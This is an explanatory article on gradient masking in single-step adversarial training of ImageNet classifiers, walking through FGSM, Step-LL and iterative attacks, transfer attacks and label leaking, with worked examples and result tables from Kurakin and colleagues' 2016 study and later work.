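# Gradient masking from single-step adversarial training on ImageNet

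## Adversarial examples, one-step attacks and adversarial training

Gradient masking is a way that defences against deliberately altered inputs fail in neural networks. Most attacks on an image classifier use its gradient to work out which way to change each pixel. Masking makes the gradient a poor guide, but altered images that fool the network still lie close to the originals, and an attacker can find them by other means. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) produced a large case of it in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained classifiers on altered images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and the models withstood attacks that take one gradient step but failed against attacks that take many.

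An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the model may still classify it correctly. In most of this literature, an "adversarial image" is any image that an attack produces.

The size of an adversarial change is usually limited by epsilon ($\epsilon$), the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. With $\epsilon = 16$ on the 0–255 scale, a pixel of value 100 can take any value from 84 to 116, and every pixel in the image can change by the full amount at once. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used values no higher than 16 because people see such changes as faint noise, if at all. Some papers write the same bound as 16/256. Work on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten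 digits, scales pixels to the range 0 to 1 and often allows changes of 0.3, a far larger share of the range.

### The fast gradient sign method

A classifier's loss $J(x, y)$ is the number that training tries to make small. For most image classifiers it is $-\log p(y \mid x)$, so it is large when the model gives the correct class $y$ a low probability. An attacker wants to push it up. The gradient $g = \nabla_x J(x, y)$ lists, pixel by pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value rises, and one run of backpropagation (the procedure that training itself uses to adjust the model's parameters) computes the whole list. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

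$$J(x+\delta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

Each $\delta_i$ appears in one term only and has its own limit, $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon$, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. A term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and the full size $\epsilon$; it then contributes $\epsilon |g_i|$. No other choice within the limit does better. The exact maximiser of the linearised loss is therefore

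$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y_{true})\big).$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The method uses only the sign of each pixel's derivative, so a pixel with a tiny derivative changes as much as one with a large derivative.

Suppose a classifier for three-pixel images computes the score $s = 0.03x_1 - 0.02x_2 + 0.01x_3$, gives "cat" the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and answers "cat" when $s$ is positive and "dog" otherwise. For the cat image (100, 120, 30), the score is $3.0 - 2.4 + 0.3 = 0.9$, the probability of "cat" is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. Because the correct label is "cat", a higher score means a lower loss, so the signs of the loss gradient (minus, plus, minus) are opposite to those of the weights. With $\epsilon = 16$, FGSM returns (84, 136, 14). The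 score is now $2.52 - 2.72 + 0.14 = -0.06$, the probability of "cat" drops to 0.485, the loss rises to 0.72, and the answer is "dog". Adding 16 to all three pixels would change each pixel by the same amount, but would raise the score by 0.32 and make "cat" more probable.

The score fell by $16 \times (0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01) = 0.96$. Goodfellow and colleagues note that in general the shift is $\epsilon m n$ for $n$ pixels with average weight size $m$, so it grows with the number of pixels even though the limit per pixel, $\epsilon$, is fixed. With 3,000 pixels of the same average weight size, an $\epsilon$ of 0.016 would lower the score by the same amount. Random noise doesn't shift the score this way because its effects cancel out on average.

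FGSM is exact for this toy example because the score is a linear function of the pixels and the loss always falls as the score rises. Deep networks are not linear in the pixels. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that the path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network's function. On a deep network, FGSM therefore uses the slope of the loss at the original image to estimate the loss at distance $\epsilon$, and gradient masking depends on how accurate that estimate is.

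### Another target, and smaller steps

FGSM uses the true label and pushes away from it, towards no class in particular. On ImageNet, with its many breeds of dog, that tends to swap one breed for a similar one. The one-step least-likely-class attack (Step-LL) picks the class to which the model gives the lowest probability, $y_{LL} = \arg\min_y p(y \mid x)$, and moves towards it:

$$x^{adv} = x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y_{LL})\big).$$

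The sign is negative because the attacker is now trying to lower the loss for a wrong class. Step-LL does not use the true label, which turned out to matter a good deal for training.

An iterative attack replaces the one large step with many small ones and computes a fresh gradient at each stop:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{N+1} = Clip_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_N + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_N, y_{true}))\big\}.$$

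This version goes by the name I-FGSM. Iter-LL has $-\alpha$ in place of $+\alpha$ and $y_{LL}$ in place of $y_{true}$. The clipping keeps each pixel within its allowance and within the range of valid values. For a proposed pixel value $x'_i$ and an original value $x_i$ it returns

$$\min\{255,\; x_i + \epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i - \epsilon,\; x'_i\}\}.$$

In the physical-world paper, Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and took $\min(\epsilon + 4,\, 1.25\epsilon)$ steps. At $\epsilon = 16$ this gives 20 steps, four more than the attack needs to reach the edge of the allowed box. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) ran projected gradient descent (PGD) as the same iteration, started from a random point inside the box. Later variants, including attacks that carry momentum from step to step, keep this basic procedure.

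Iteration doesn't help on the three-pixel classifier. The signs of the gradient are the same everywhere, so sixteen steps of size 1 arrive at (84, 136, 14), the same point FGSM reached in one step. Iteration helps only where the loss is curved, and it helps much more on real networks. Kurakin and colleagues report that FGSM brings an undefended ImageNet model to an error rate of 63% to 69% for $\epsilon$ between 2 and 32, while Iter-LL can produce images that the model misclassifies more than 99% of the time.

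### Who attacks, and how papers keep score

The formulas above assume a white-box attacker, who has the target's parameters and can compute its gradient. Two weaker attackers matter as well.

A transfer attacker computes the perturbation on another model and applies it unchanged to the target. This works because models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes on the same altered images. In their competition report, Kurakin and colleagues put the share of adversarial examples that transfer at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) assume that this attacker knows the target's architecture and training procedure, but not its parameters, and cannot interact with the target while constructing the attack.

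A query attacker may send inputs to the target and look at what comes back. If class probabilities come back, the attacker can nudge the input, watch the probabilities move and estimate the gradient that way. Bare labels can be enough too. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used only the labels from a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind to train a substitute model of their own, then ran FGSM on the substitute. MetaMind's classifier got 84.24% of the results wrong. (This attack mixes the two kinds: it needs queries to build the substitute, and transfer to do the damage.)

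A white-box attacker can ignore the target model's parameters and use any attack that works without them, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as any transfer attack under the same perturbation limit. If perturbations computed on another model do more harm than those computed from the target's own gradient, the white-box attack used was weak, and the target's gradient is the likely cause.

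Papers report such comparisons as accuracy, error rate or attack success rate, which are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly, and error rate is the share it labels incorrectly. Papers usually give both as top-1 (the model's first choice must be right) or top-5 (the right class must be among its first five). Definitions of attack success rate vary. Papernot and colleagues divide the number of misclassified adversarial images by the number of all adversarial images, which gives the error rate on those images. Other work counts only images that the model labeled correctly before the attack, because the attack did not cause the other errors.

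An attack's error rate on all images can differ from its success rate on the images the model originally classified correctly. Suppose a model labels 780 of 1,000 clean photographs correctly, and an attack causes it to misclassify 390 of those while the other 220 stay wrong. Accuracy under attack is 39% and the error rate is 61%, but the success rate is 390 out of 780, or 50%. The error rate includes the 220 photographs the model already got wrong, so it would be 22% even if the attack had no effect.

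### Training on the attack

Adversarial training feeds a model altered images with their correct labels while it learns. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over the parameters $\theta$ of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The bound $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ is again the per-pixel limit, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images and their labels. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the worst permitted change to an image, and in the outer minimization, the defender chooses parameters for which even the worst change does little harm. A small inner maximum guarantees that every permitted perturbation does little harm, including those that no known attack would find.

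Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so adversarial training approximates it with an attack. An ordinary training step needs one gradient computation per example, with respect to the parameters. FGSM or Step-LL adds one more, with respect to the pixels, and an iterative attack adds one for every step it takes. With the 20 steps above, that is 21 computations per example instead of two, or roughly ten times as much computation as one-step adversarial training. This is a strong argument for one-step attacks when a model already takes many machines to train.

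Training on FGSM images also seemed to work. Goodfellow and colleagues minimized the average of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM images, recomputing the perturbations against the current model throughout training. On MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, the error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Adversarial training with a one-step attack substitutes the loss the attack reaches for the inner maximum. That loss is only a lower bound, because the attack finds a permitted perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so reducing it doesn't guarantee that the maximum falls. The bound is tight only while the network stays close to linear around the image, and training can make the network less linear there.

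### Gradient masking

Papernot and colleagues coined the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Their example is replacing the neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no gradient to follow. They argued that all such defences hide the directions in which the model is sensitive without making it less sensitive, and that an attacker can learn those directions elsewhere.

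Suppose the owner of the three-pixel classifier rounds its output, so that it returns exactly 1 for "cat" and exactly 0 for "dog". The gradient is now zero almost everywhere, so FGSM, which uses the gradient's signs, returns the original image, and the classifier appears perfectly robust by this test. But rounding does not move the boundary between "cat" and "dog", and (84, 136, 14) is still on the wrong side of it. An attacker who has trained a similar classifier, with weights of, say, 0.025, −0.03 and 0.005, can use that classifier's gradient instead. Its signs are the same as those of the original classifier's gradient before rounding, so FGSM produces the same image as before, which the rounded classifier labels "dog".

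The borrowed gradient has to be close to the target's for the attack to work. If the attacker's third weight had the opposite sign, the result would be (84, 136, 46), with a score of 0.26, and the model would still classify it as a cat. For real networks, how well the gradients agree has to be measured. Papernot and colleagues compared the gradient signs of their substitutes with those of the target on the MNIST test images and found a correlation far too strong to be due to chance.

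Papernot and colleagues then tested the idea on two defences. Defensive distillation, which trains a network so that its gradients shrink around the training images, stopped FGSM computed on the defended model itself, but FGSM computed on an undefended substitute succeeded at every setting of the defence. The results for adversarial training depended on the size of the perturbations used in training. After training on FGSM images with $\epsilon = 0.15$, an attack at $\epsilon = 0.3$ succeeded 10.12% of the time using the model's own gradient and 38.54% using the substitute's. The model's own gradient should have given the stronger attack if it were a reliable guide to the model's weaknesses. After training with $\epsilon = 0.3$, the two figures were 0.91% and 1.31%, and Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against larger perturbations does protect against the transfer attack. That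 conclusion deserves some caution because it rests on one small data set of digits.

A defender can cause gradient masking without meaning to. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines gradient masking as gradients that are not useful for finding adversarial examples, and treats it as a matter of degree. The earlier competition report by Kurakin and colleagues lists many forms of adversarial training among the unintended cases. It also distinguishes models with no gradient, models whose gradient is zero in most places, and models whose gradient points away from the decision boundary. The last kind is the hardest to notice because the attack still runs and returns a full-size perturbation, even though that perturbation is weak.

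## The 2016 ImageNet experiment

Before 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on small data sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Kurakin and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using Inception v3, an image classifier that labels about 78% of the validation photographs correctly. In their paper, published at the ICLR conference in 2017, they wrote that adversarial training "provides the most security of any known defense". That was a judgment about the defences of 2016, and part of the reasoning behind it was refuted the following year.

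### How they built each batch

A network trains in small steps. At each step it processes a batch of images, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on that batch. Kurakin and colleagues changed the contents of the batch:

1. Read 32 labelled images from the training set.
2. Compute adversarial versions of 16 of them, using the network's current parameters.
3. Put the 16 altered images in place of their originals, with the correct labels, and leave the other 16 images alone.
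4. Take one training step on the mixed batch, then start again with new images.

Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on both versions of every image. Here each image enters the batch in one version only, so the batch stays at 32. The loss also gives the two kinds of image different weights:

$$Loss = \frac{S_{clean} + \lambda S_{adv}}{(m-k)+\lambda k},$$

where $S_{clean}$ and $S_{adv}$ are the total losses on the clean and the altered images, $m = 32$ is the size of the batch, $k = 16$ is the number of altered images and $\lambda = 0.3$ is the weight of an altered image relative to a clean one. The denominator comes to $16 + 0.3 \times 16 = 20.8$. Altered images make up half of the batch but carry only $4.8/20.8$, or 23%, of the weight. If the clean images have an average loss of 1 and the altered ones an average loss of 2, the batch loss is $(16 + 9.6)/20.8 = 1.23$, where a plain average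 would give 1.5.

Altering 16 of the 32 images in each batch was a compromise between adversarial and clean accuracy. At $\epsilon = 16$, the trained network correctly classified 65.8% of one-step adversarial images with 4 altered images per batch, 75.4% with 16, and 75.8% with all 32. Going from 16 to 32 therefore barely improved adversarial accuracy, and it lowered clean accuracy from 77.6% to 76.3%.

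### Why clean and altered images shared a batch

Inception v3 uses batch normalisation, which subtracts each feature's average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. At test time the network may have to classify a single image, so it uses averages of these statistics stored during training. Kurakin and colleagues recommend batch normalisation for adversarial training at this scale, and they found it important that every batch contain both clean and altered images. They give no reason, but it may be that separate batches would create a mismatch between training and testing. The network would learn to classify each kind of image normalised by its own batch statistics, but at test time it would normalise both kinds with a single stored set that matched neither.

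Later work cast doubt on this advice. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a ResNet-152, another standard image classifier, on images from a 30-step attack with $\epsilon = 16$, and then tested it with a 2,000-step attack aimed at random wrong classes. Accuracy under attack was 20.9% when each training batch mixed clean and adversarial images, and 39.2% when training used only adversarial images. When they kept the clean images but gave each kind of image its own normalisation statistics, accuracy was 38.3%, so they attributed the drop to the shared statistics rather than to the clean images themselves. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) supports this explanation by showing that stored means and variances differ markedly between two smaller ImageNet networks, one trained on clean images and the other on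 adversarial images.

Mixed batches are unlikely to have ruined the 2016 experiment. Xie and Yuille found no such problem at $\epsilon = 8$, and most of the perturbations in the 2016 training were smaller than that. Xie and Yuille also trained on a strong attack, for which the batch's composition can determine how much robustness the network gains. Kurakin and colleagues trained on a one-step attack, and the weakness of that attack is a simpler explanation for why their models failed under iterative attacks.

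### The size and kind of perturbation

Kurakin and colleagues first trained with one fixed $\epsilon$, and the networks became robust only to perturbations of that size. Except where values are clipped to the valid pixel range, a one-step attack changes nearly every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$. With a fixed $\epsilon$, the network therefore trains only on clean images and on images at one distance from them.

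To remedy this, they drew $\epsilon$ at random for each image, using the absolute value of a sample from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, cut off at 16. About 72% of such draws are below 8, the average is about 5.8, and only about 9% are above 12. So the model they later tested at $\epsilon = 16$ was trained on rather few perturbations of that size.

Kurakin and colleagues also compared several one-step attacks for generating training images, testing each network with FGSM after 90,000 training steps. At $\epsilon = 16$, a network without adversarial training classified 36.7% of the FGSM images correctly. Training on Step-LL images raised this to 72.2%, and training on one-step images aimed at a random class raised it to 72.5%. Training on random noise of the same size gave 32.7%, lower than with no adversarial training. Training on FGSM images gave the highest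 accuracy, 83.2%, but this exceeded the same network's accuracy on clean images, an artefact of building the perturbation from the true label. They chose Step-LL for their main experiments.

### The scale of the run

Fifty machines trained the network together, each with a batch of 32, so each parameter update used 1,600 images. The optimiser was RMSProp, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, with a learning rate of 0.045. Accuracy peaked after 130,000 to 150,000 updates, and longer training could lower it by a fraction of a percent. After 150,000 updates the network had processed 240 million images, which Tramèr and colleagues count as about 187 passes over the training set.

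The first 10,000 updates used only clean images, for convenience, so that many experiments could start from the same partly trained network. Delaying adversarial training for longer reduced accuracy on strongly perturbed images by up to 4%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training without dropout and label smoothing, two standard regularisers. This raised accuracy on adversarial images by 1 to 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by up to half a point.

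One-step training made all this affordable. With half of the images altered, a batch needs 48 gradient computations, against 352 with a 20-step attack.

### Accuracy under one-step and iterative attacks

The figures below are top-1 accuracies in percent on the 50,000 validation images. "Adversarial" means training on Step-LL images as described above, and I-FGSM is the 2016 paper's "basic iterative method". The Step-LL rows come from separate evaluations, so the clean accuracies differ slightly.

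| Attack | Training | Clean | $\epsilon=2$ | $\epsilon=4$ | $\epsilon=8$ | $\epsilon=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | ordinary | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Step-LL | adversarial | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Iter-LL | ordinary | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Iter-LL | adversarial | 77.4 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| I-FGSM | ordinary | 78.3 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
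| I-FGSM | adversarial | 77.4 | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |

The training looks almost completely successful against Step-LL. At $\epsilon = 16$, it raised accuracy under this attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, within four points of the accuracy on clean images, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. Kurakin and colleagues also found that training on any one-step method increased robustness to all the other one-step methods they tried.

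Step-LL did slightly less harm to the trained model at $\epsilon = 8$ than at $\epsilon = 2$. The best possible attack can never get weaker as $\epsilon$ grows, because an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 8 may also change it by only 2. Step-LL was therefore not finding the worst permitted perturbation for the trained model. The same is true for the ordinary model, which shows a similar pattern between 8 and 16, so the pattern alone does not prove gradient masking.

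Iter-LL produced much more damaging adversarial examples than the single-step attack. At $\epsilon = 16$, the trained model classified 1.5% of the images correctly and the ordinary model 0.7%. Even at $\epsilon = 2$, where Iter-LL takes only two or three steps of size 1, the trained model's accuracy fell to 29.1%, compared with 73.5% under a single step of the same total size. Adversarial examples therefore remained close to almost every image, and the training had mostly prevented a single gradient step from reaching them.

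Under I-FGSM, the adversarially trained model scored 23.2%, slightly worse than the ordinary model's 25.9%. With 50,000 test images, this 2.7-point gap is far too large to be explained by which images were chosen, but networks also vary between training runs. In another of the paper's experiments, an Inception v3 given the same kind of adversarial training scored 21.0%. That is 2.2 points below the first adversarially trained model, a difference nearly as large as the gap between that model and the ordinary one. The safest reading is that adversarial training did not help against I-FGSM.

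The 2016 attack was much weaker than it could have been, so the 23.2% also shouldn't be read as robustness left over after the attack. On images that the ordinary Inception v3 had classified correctly, the 2016 version of I-FGSM succeeded about two times in three. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) ran I-FGSM against an ordinary Inception v3 at the same $\epsilon$ and succeeded on all 1,000 of their images, which the model had also classified correctly before the attack. They took 10 steps of size 1.6, while Kurakin and colleagues took 20 steps of size 1. That difference seems too small to explain the gap in success rates, and the cause of the gap is unclear.

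### Larger models and other activations

Kurakin and colleagues suspected that a network needs spare capacity to classify both clean and adversarial images well. They first made Inception v3 deeper by adding two blocks of layers. Adversarial training lowered the deeper model's accuracy on clean images by 0.6 points, to 78.1%, compared with a loss of 0.8 points for the standard model. Under Step-LL, the deeper model did better than the standard model at $\epsilon = 2$ (75.4% against 73.5%) but hardly better at $\epsilon = 16$ (74.4% against 73.9%).

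Extra depth changes the architecture in many ways at once, so they ran a more controlled experiment on width. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolutional layer by a factor $\rho$ between 0.5 and 2, and for each $\rho$ trained one network with adversarial training and one without. Because wider networks were also more accurate on clean images, they measured robustness as the ratio of accuracy on adversarial images to accuracy on clean images. A ratio of 1 means that the attack does not reduce accuracy. For the standard-size model with adversarial training, the ratio under Step-LL at $\epsilon = 16$ is $73.9/77.6 = 0.95$.

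Without adversarial training, networks of medium width had the best ratio. With adversarial training, the ratio rose with width and approached 1 for one-step attacks at twice the normal width. Wider networks also tended to do better under iterative attacks, with some exceptions, but none had a ratio near 1.

A ratio near 1 under one-step attacks is ambiguous evidence, because the ratio would rise whether a wider network resisted perturbations better or its extra capacity just made the one-step attack miss more often. The modest gains under iterative attacks are better evidence that capacity helps. Xie and Yuille later supported this with a much stronger test. When they trained on iterative attacks, going from 152 layers to 338 improved accuracy under the 2,000-step attack by 2.4 points, and gains continued up to 638 layers.

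Kurakin and colleagues also replaced the network's activation function, the non-linear function applied to each feature. The usual choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. One alternative, which shrinks large values back towards zero, raised accuracy under Iter-LL from 30.2% to 47.0% at $\epsilon = 2$. At $\epsilon = 16$ it raised accuracy only from 1.6% to 2.4%, and it lowered accuracy under Step-LL by about ten points. Kurakin and colleagues suggested such functions as an additional measure against iterative attacks, although the models still misclassified almost every image at the largest perturbations.

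### The failed attempt at iterative training

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks, the obvious response when a model fails against them, but "were unable to gain any benefits out of it". The training took a lot of computation, did not produce robustness, and significantly reduced accuracy on clean images. They published no figures for these runs, so readers can't tell how close they came. They guessed that robustness to such a large class of inputs might need much larger models.

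Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, pointed to a different weakness in the 2016 attempt. Its iterative attack started from the clean image and so lacked PGD's random start, which makes the attack stronger. Other groups, including Xie and Yuille with the standard ResNet-152, later got iterative training to work on ImageNet. The 2016 failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the approach can work at this scale. At the time, though, it left one-step training as the only practical option, and Kurakin and colleagues had to consider what a model trained that way could still be used for despite its weakness.

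### Transfer and the case for indirect protection

Their answer depended on the attacker. Iterative attacks are a threat from a transfer attacker only if perturbations made on one network also fool another. Kurakin and colleagues measured how often this happens among four networks that had not been adversarially trained: two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starting points, a third Inception v3 with a different activation function, and Inception v4, a later design.

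For each pair of networks and each attack, the researchers altered 1,000 test images using one network (the source) and gave them to the other (the target). The transfer rate is the share of images that the target misclassified, out of those that the source classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. An attacker could apply the same filter by discarding every altered image that does not fool their own network. The table shows the results in percent at $\epsilon = 16$, with the first copy of Inception v3 as the source.

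| Attack | Error rate on the source | Transfer rate to second Inception v3 | Transfer rate to Inception v4 | Error rate on second Inception v3, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65 | 56 | 47 | 52 |
| I-FGSM | 78 | 46 | 33 | 51 |
| Iter-LL | 100 | 13 | 9 | 32 |

Iter-LL fooled its source model more reliably than any other attack, succeeding almost every time, but it transferred worst. Only 13% of its successes also fooled a second copy of the same architecture, compared with 56% for FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit because their many small steps exploit quirks of one network's parameters that another network does not share. They also found that larger perturbations transfer better. When $\epsilon$ grew from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source rose by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target rose by more than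 20%.

From these rates they inferred that the trained model had "indirect robustness against black box adversarial attacks". Iterative attacks defeat the model, but computing them directly requires its parameters, and iterative perturbations computed on another network seldom transfer. A transfer attacker would therefore have to use single-step attacks, which the model resists. In their abstract, they advised that single-step attacks are the best choice against a black box.

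Their own data gave some reason to doubt the argument. The table's last column covers an attacker who sends every altered image to the target without filtering. For that attacker, I-FGSM and FGSM were about equally harmful, with error rates of 51% and 52%, because I-FGSM fooled the source more often, which made up for its lower transfer rate. Only Iter-LL was clearly weak, with an error rate of 32%, and the target already gets roughly 22% of clean images wrong. The argument also didn't cover attackers who can query the model, although Papernot and colleagues had already published their attack on MetaMind's digit classifier.

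The premise that iterative attacks transfer poorly later proved wrong in general, though it was true of the simple ones that Kurakin and colleagues tested, computed on one network at a time. Dong and colleagues kept a running total of the gradients from earlier steps and moved along the sign of that total, which made the direction of the attack steadier. From Inception v3 to Inception v4 at $\epsilon = 16$, plain I-FGSM succeeded on 22.8% of images and FGSM on 28.2%, so the single-step attack still transferred better, as it had in 2016. With the running total, a 10-step attack succeeded on 48.8%. Plain I-FGSM also transferred much better when they computed it on several networks at once. With three other networks as the source, it fooled Inception v3 72.1% of the time, compared with 45.7% for FGSM.

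The inference also relied on the assumption, which Kurakin and colleagues had not tested, that a model that resists one-step attacks computed on its own gradient will also resist those computed on another network's gradient. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on the Inception v3 model from the 2016 experiment. Step-LL at $\epsilon = 16$ gave an error rate of 26.6% with the model's own gradient and 35.6% with the gradient of an ordinary Inception v3. The attack the model had trained on therefore did more damage when it was computed without access to the model's parameters.

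## Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found that a model trained on FGSM images classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. They trained one Inception v3 model on FGSM images and another on Step-LL images, for 150,000 steps each, and tested each with the attack used in its training. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Attack in training and test | Clean | $\epsilon=2$ | $\epsilon=4$ | $\epsilon=8$ | $\epsilon=16$ |
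|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| Step-LL | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

At $\epsilon = 16$, FGSM raised the model's accuracy by 10.4 points. The model had misclassified 23.4% of the clean photographs, so the attack corrected at least 44% of those mistakes. Step-LL lowered the other model's accuracy by 5.3 points, as one expects from an attack.

FGSM raised the model's accuracy instead of lowering it, which Kurakin and colleagues attributed to the use of the true label in the FGSM formula. A one-step attack that uses the true label changes the image in a simple, predictable way. Because the change depends on the label, a model can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it. They saw a weaker form of the same effect with other one-step attacks that use the true label, but not with iterative attacks, presumably because many small steps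 produce more varied perturbations.

### What counts as a leaked label

Kurakin and colleagues define a label as leaked if and only if the model correctly classifies an adversarial image built with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding adversarial image built without it. The definition does not depend on how the model classifies the clean image.

A natural label-free version of FGSM uses the model's predicted label in place of the true one. When the model classifies the clean image correctly, the two labels agree and both attacks produce the same image. With this version, only images the model misclassifies when clean can leak their labels.

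Labels can also leak without pushing accuracy above the clean level. Kurakin and colleagues found leaking in the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM images. It was greatest at $\epsilon = 0.3$ on the 0–1 scale, where the model leaked 79 labels on the 10,000 test images. FGSM caused many more errors than leaking corrected, so the error rate on attacked images stayed above the clean error rate at all seven values of $\epsilon$ they list. This is why nobody had noticed the effect. Leaking is also limited on MNIST because the model makes few mistakes on clean digits for a leaked label to correct.

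### How the label gets into the perturbation

An image classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$. With the usual loss, the gradient for a label $c$ is

$$\nabla_x J(x,c) = \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k \;-\; \nabla_x z_c .$$

The sum depends only on the image and the network. The last term depends on the label and has a minus sign, so a step along this gradient lowers the score of class $c$ relative to the others. FGSM sets $c$ to the true class, so its perturbation contains a pattern that lowers the true class's relative score, even on images where the network favours another class.

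A blog post, *Label Leaking in Adversarial Training*, argues that this pattern is easy to learn because images of the same class activate a network in similar ways, which makes the label term nearly the same for all of them. The post tests the idea on MNIST by fitting a linear classifier to only the signs of a small, untrained network's gradients. It gives the result as "96% validation error" but treats it as a success, so the figure is evidently an accuracy. This is suggestive evidence at best. The gradient also depends on the image, so the classifier may have recognised some digits from traces of their shape, and the test had no control with shuffled labels.

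### A classifier that reverses its answer

A small example shows how a network could exploit the pattern. A classifier computes a linear score from 100 pixels, with every weight equal to 1 or $-1$, and predicts class $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of the score. All clean images score strictly between $-3$ and 3, and the classifier is right on, say, 77% of them.

FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.1$ moves each pixel by 0.1 in the harmful direction, so the score shifts by $100 \times 0.1 = 10$ against the true label. Images of class $+1$ end up between $-13$ and $-7$, and images of class $-1$ between 7 and 13. No clean image scores near these values, so the size of the score shows that the image was attacked, and its sign reveals the true label.

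A modified classifier is identical except that it gives the opposite answer when the score exceeds 7 in absolute value. Its predictions and gradients on clean images are unchanged, so FGSM computes the same perturbations, but the classifier is now right on every FGSM image. The table shows two images of class $+1$, one that the classifier gets right when clean and one that it gets wrong.

| Input | Clean score 2 | Clean score $-1$ |
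|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 2, answer $+1$, right | $-1$, answer $-1$, wrong |
| FGSM with the true label, $\epsilon=0.1$ | $-8$, reversed to $+1$, right | $-11$, reversed to $+1$, right |
| FGSM with the predicted label, $\epsilon=0.1$ | $-8$, reversed to $+1$, right | 9, reversed to $-1$, wrong |
| FGSM with the true label, $\epsilon=0.04$ | $-2$, answer $-1$, wrong | $-5$, answer $-1$, wrong |

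The label of the image with a clean score of $-1$ has leaked. Over the whole test set, accuracy is 77% on clean images and 100% on FGSM images. If the perturbation is computed from the predicted label instead, the step pushes the score away from the classifier's original prediction, the reversal restores that prediction, and accuracy on FGSM images falls to 77%.

A step of 0.04 shifts the score by only 4. This moves the score of every correctly classified image across zero but never past 7, so the reversal doesn't occur and the classifier is wrong on every image. Its accuracy is 100% against the attack it trained on, which uses a step more than twice as large.

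### A rival explanation

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, reported label leaking in a network that was never trained on perturbations built from true labels. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on Step-LL images from CIFAR-10. At $\epsilon = 16$, it classified 95.2% of FGSM images correctly, compared with 92.3% of clean images. They concluded that leaking is "a natural result of the adversarial training" and proposed that the shape of the loss causes it.

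They measured that shape on smaller, 20-layer networks by computing the correlation between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at its FGSM version, averaged over 128 test images. If the correlation is high, a larger step in the same direction keeps raising the loss. For the network trained on Step-LL images, the correlation fell quickly as the step grew and was slightly negative for $\epsilon$ between 1 and 3. Where it is negative, going further along the original gradient lowers the loss, so a large enough step could leave the image easier to classify than before.

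*Label Leaking in Adversarial Training* trained a 110-layer ResNet on FGSM images from CIFAR-10 and got 92.12% accuracy on clean images and 94.81% on FGSM images at $\epsilon = 6$. Along the FGSM direction, the loss rose and then fell, and at $\epsilon = 6$ it was below its starting value. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) found that during single-step training on MNIST, the perturbation's effect on the loss grew at first and then decayed rapidly.

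But a falling loss doesn't fully explain the results of Na and colleagues. The network that scored 95.2% on FGSM images scored 90.7% on Step-LL images with perturbations of the same size, 1.6 points below its clean accuracy. Its accuracy rose above the clean level only when the test attack used the true label. Kurakin and colleagues also found that this excess disappeared when they built the images without true labels. Their explanation, however, is hard to reconcile with the training data of Na and colleagues, which contained no true-label perturbations for the network to learn from.

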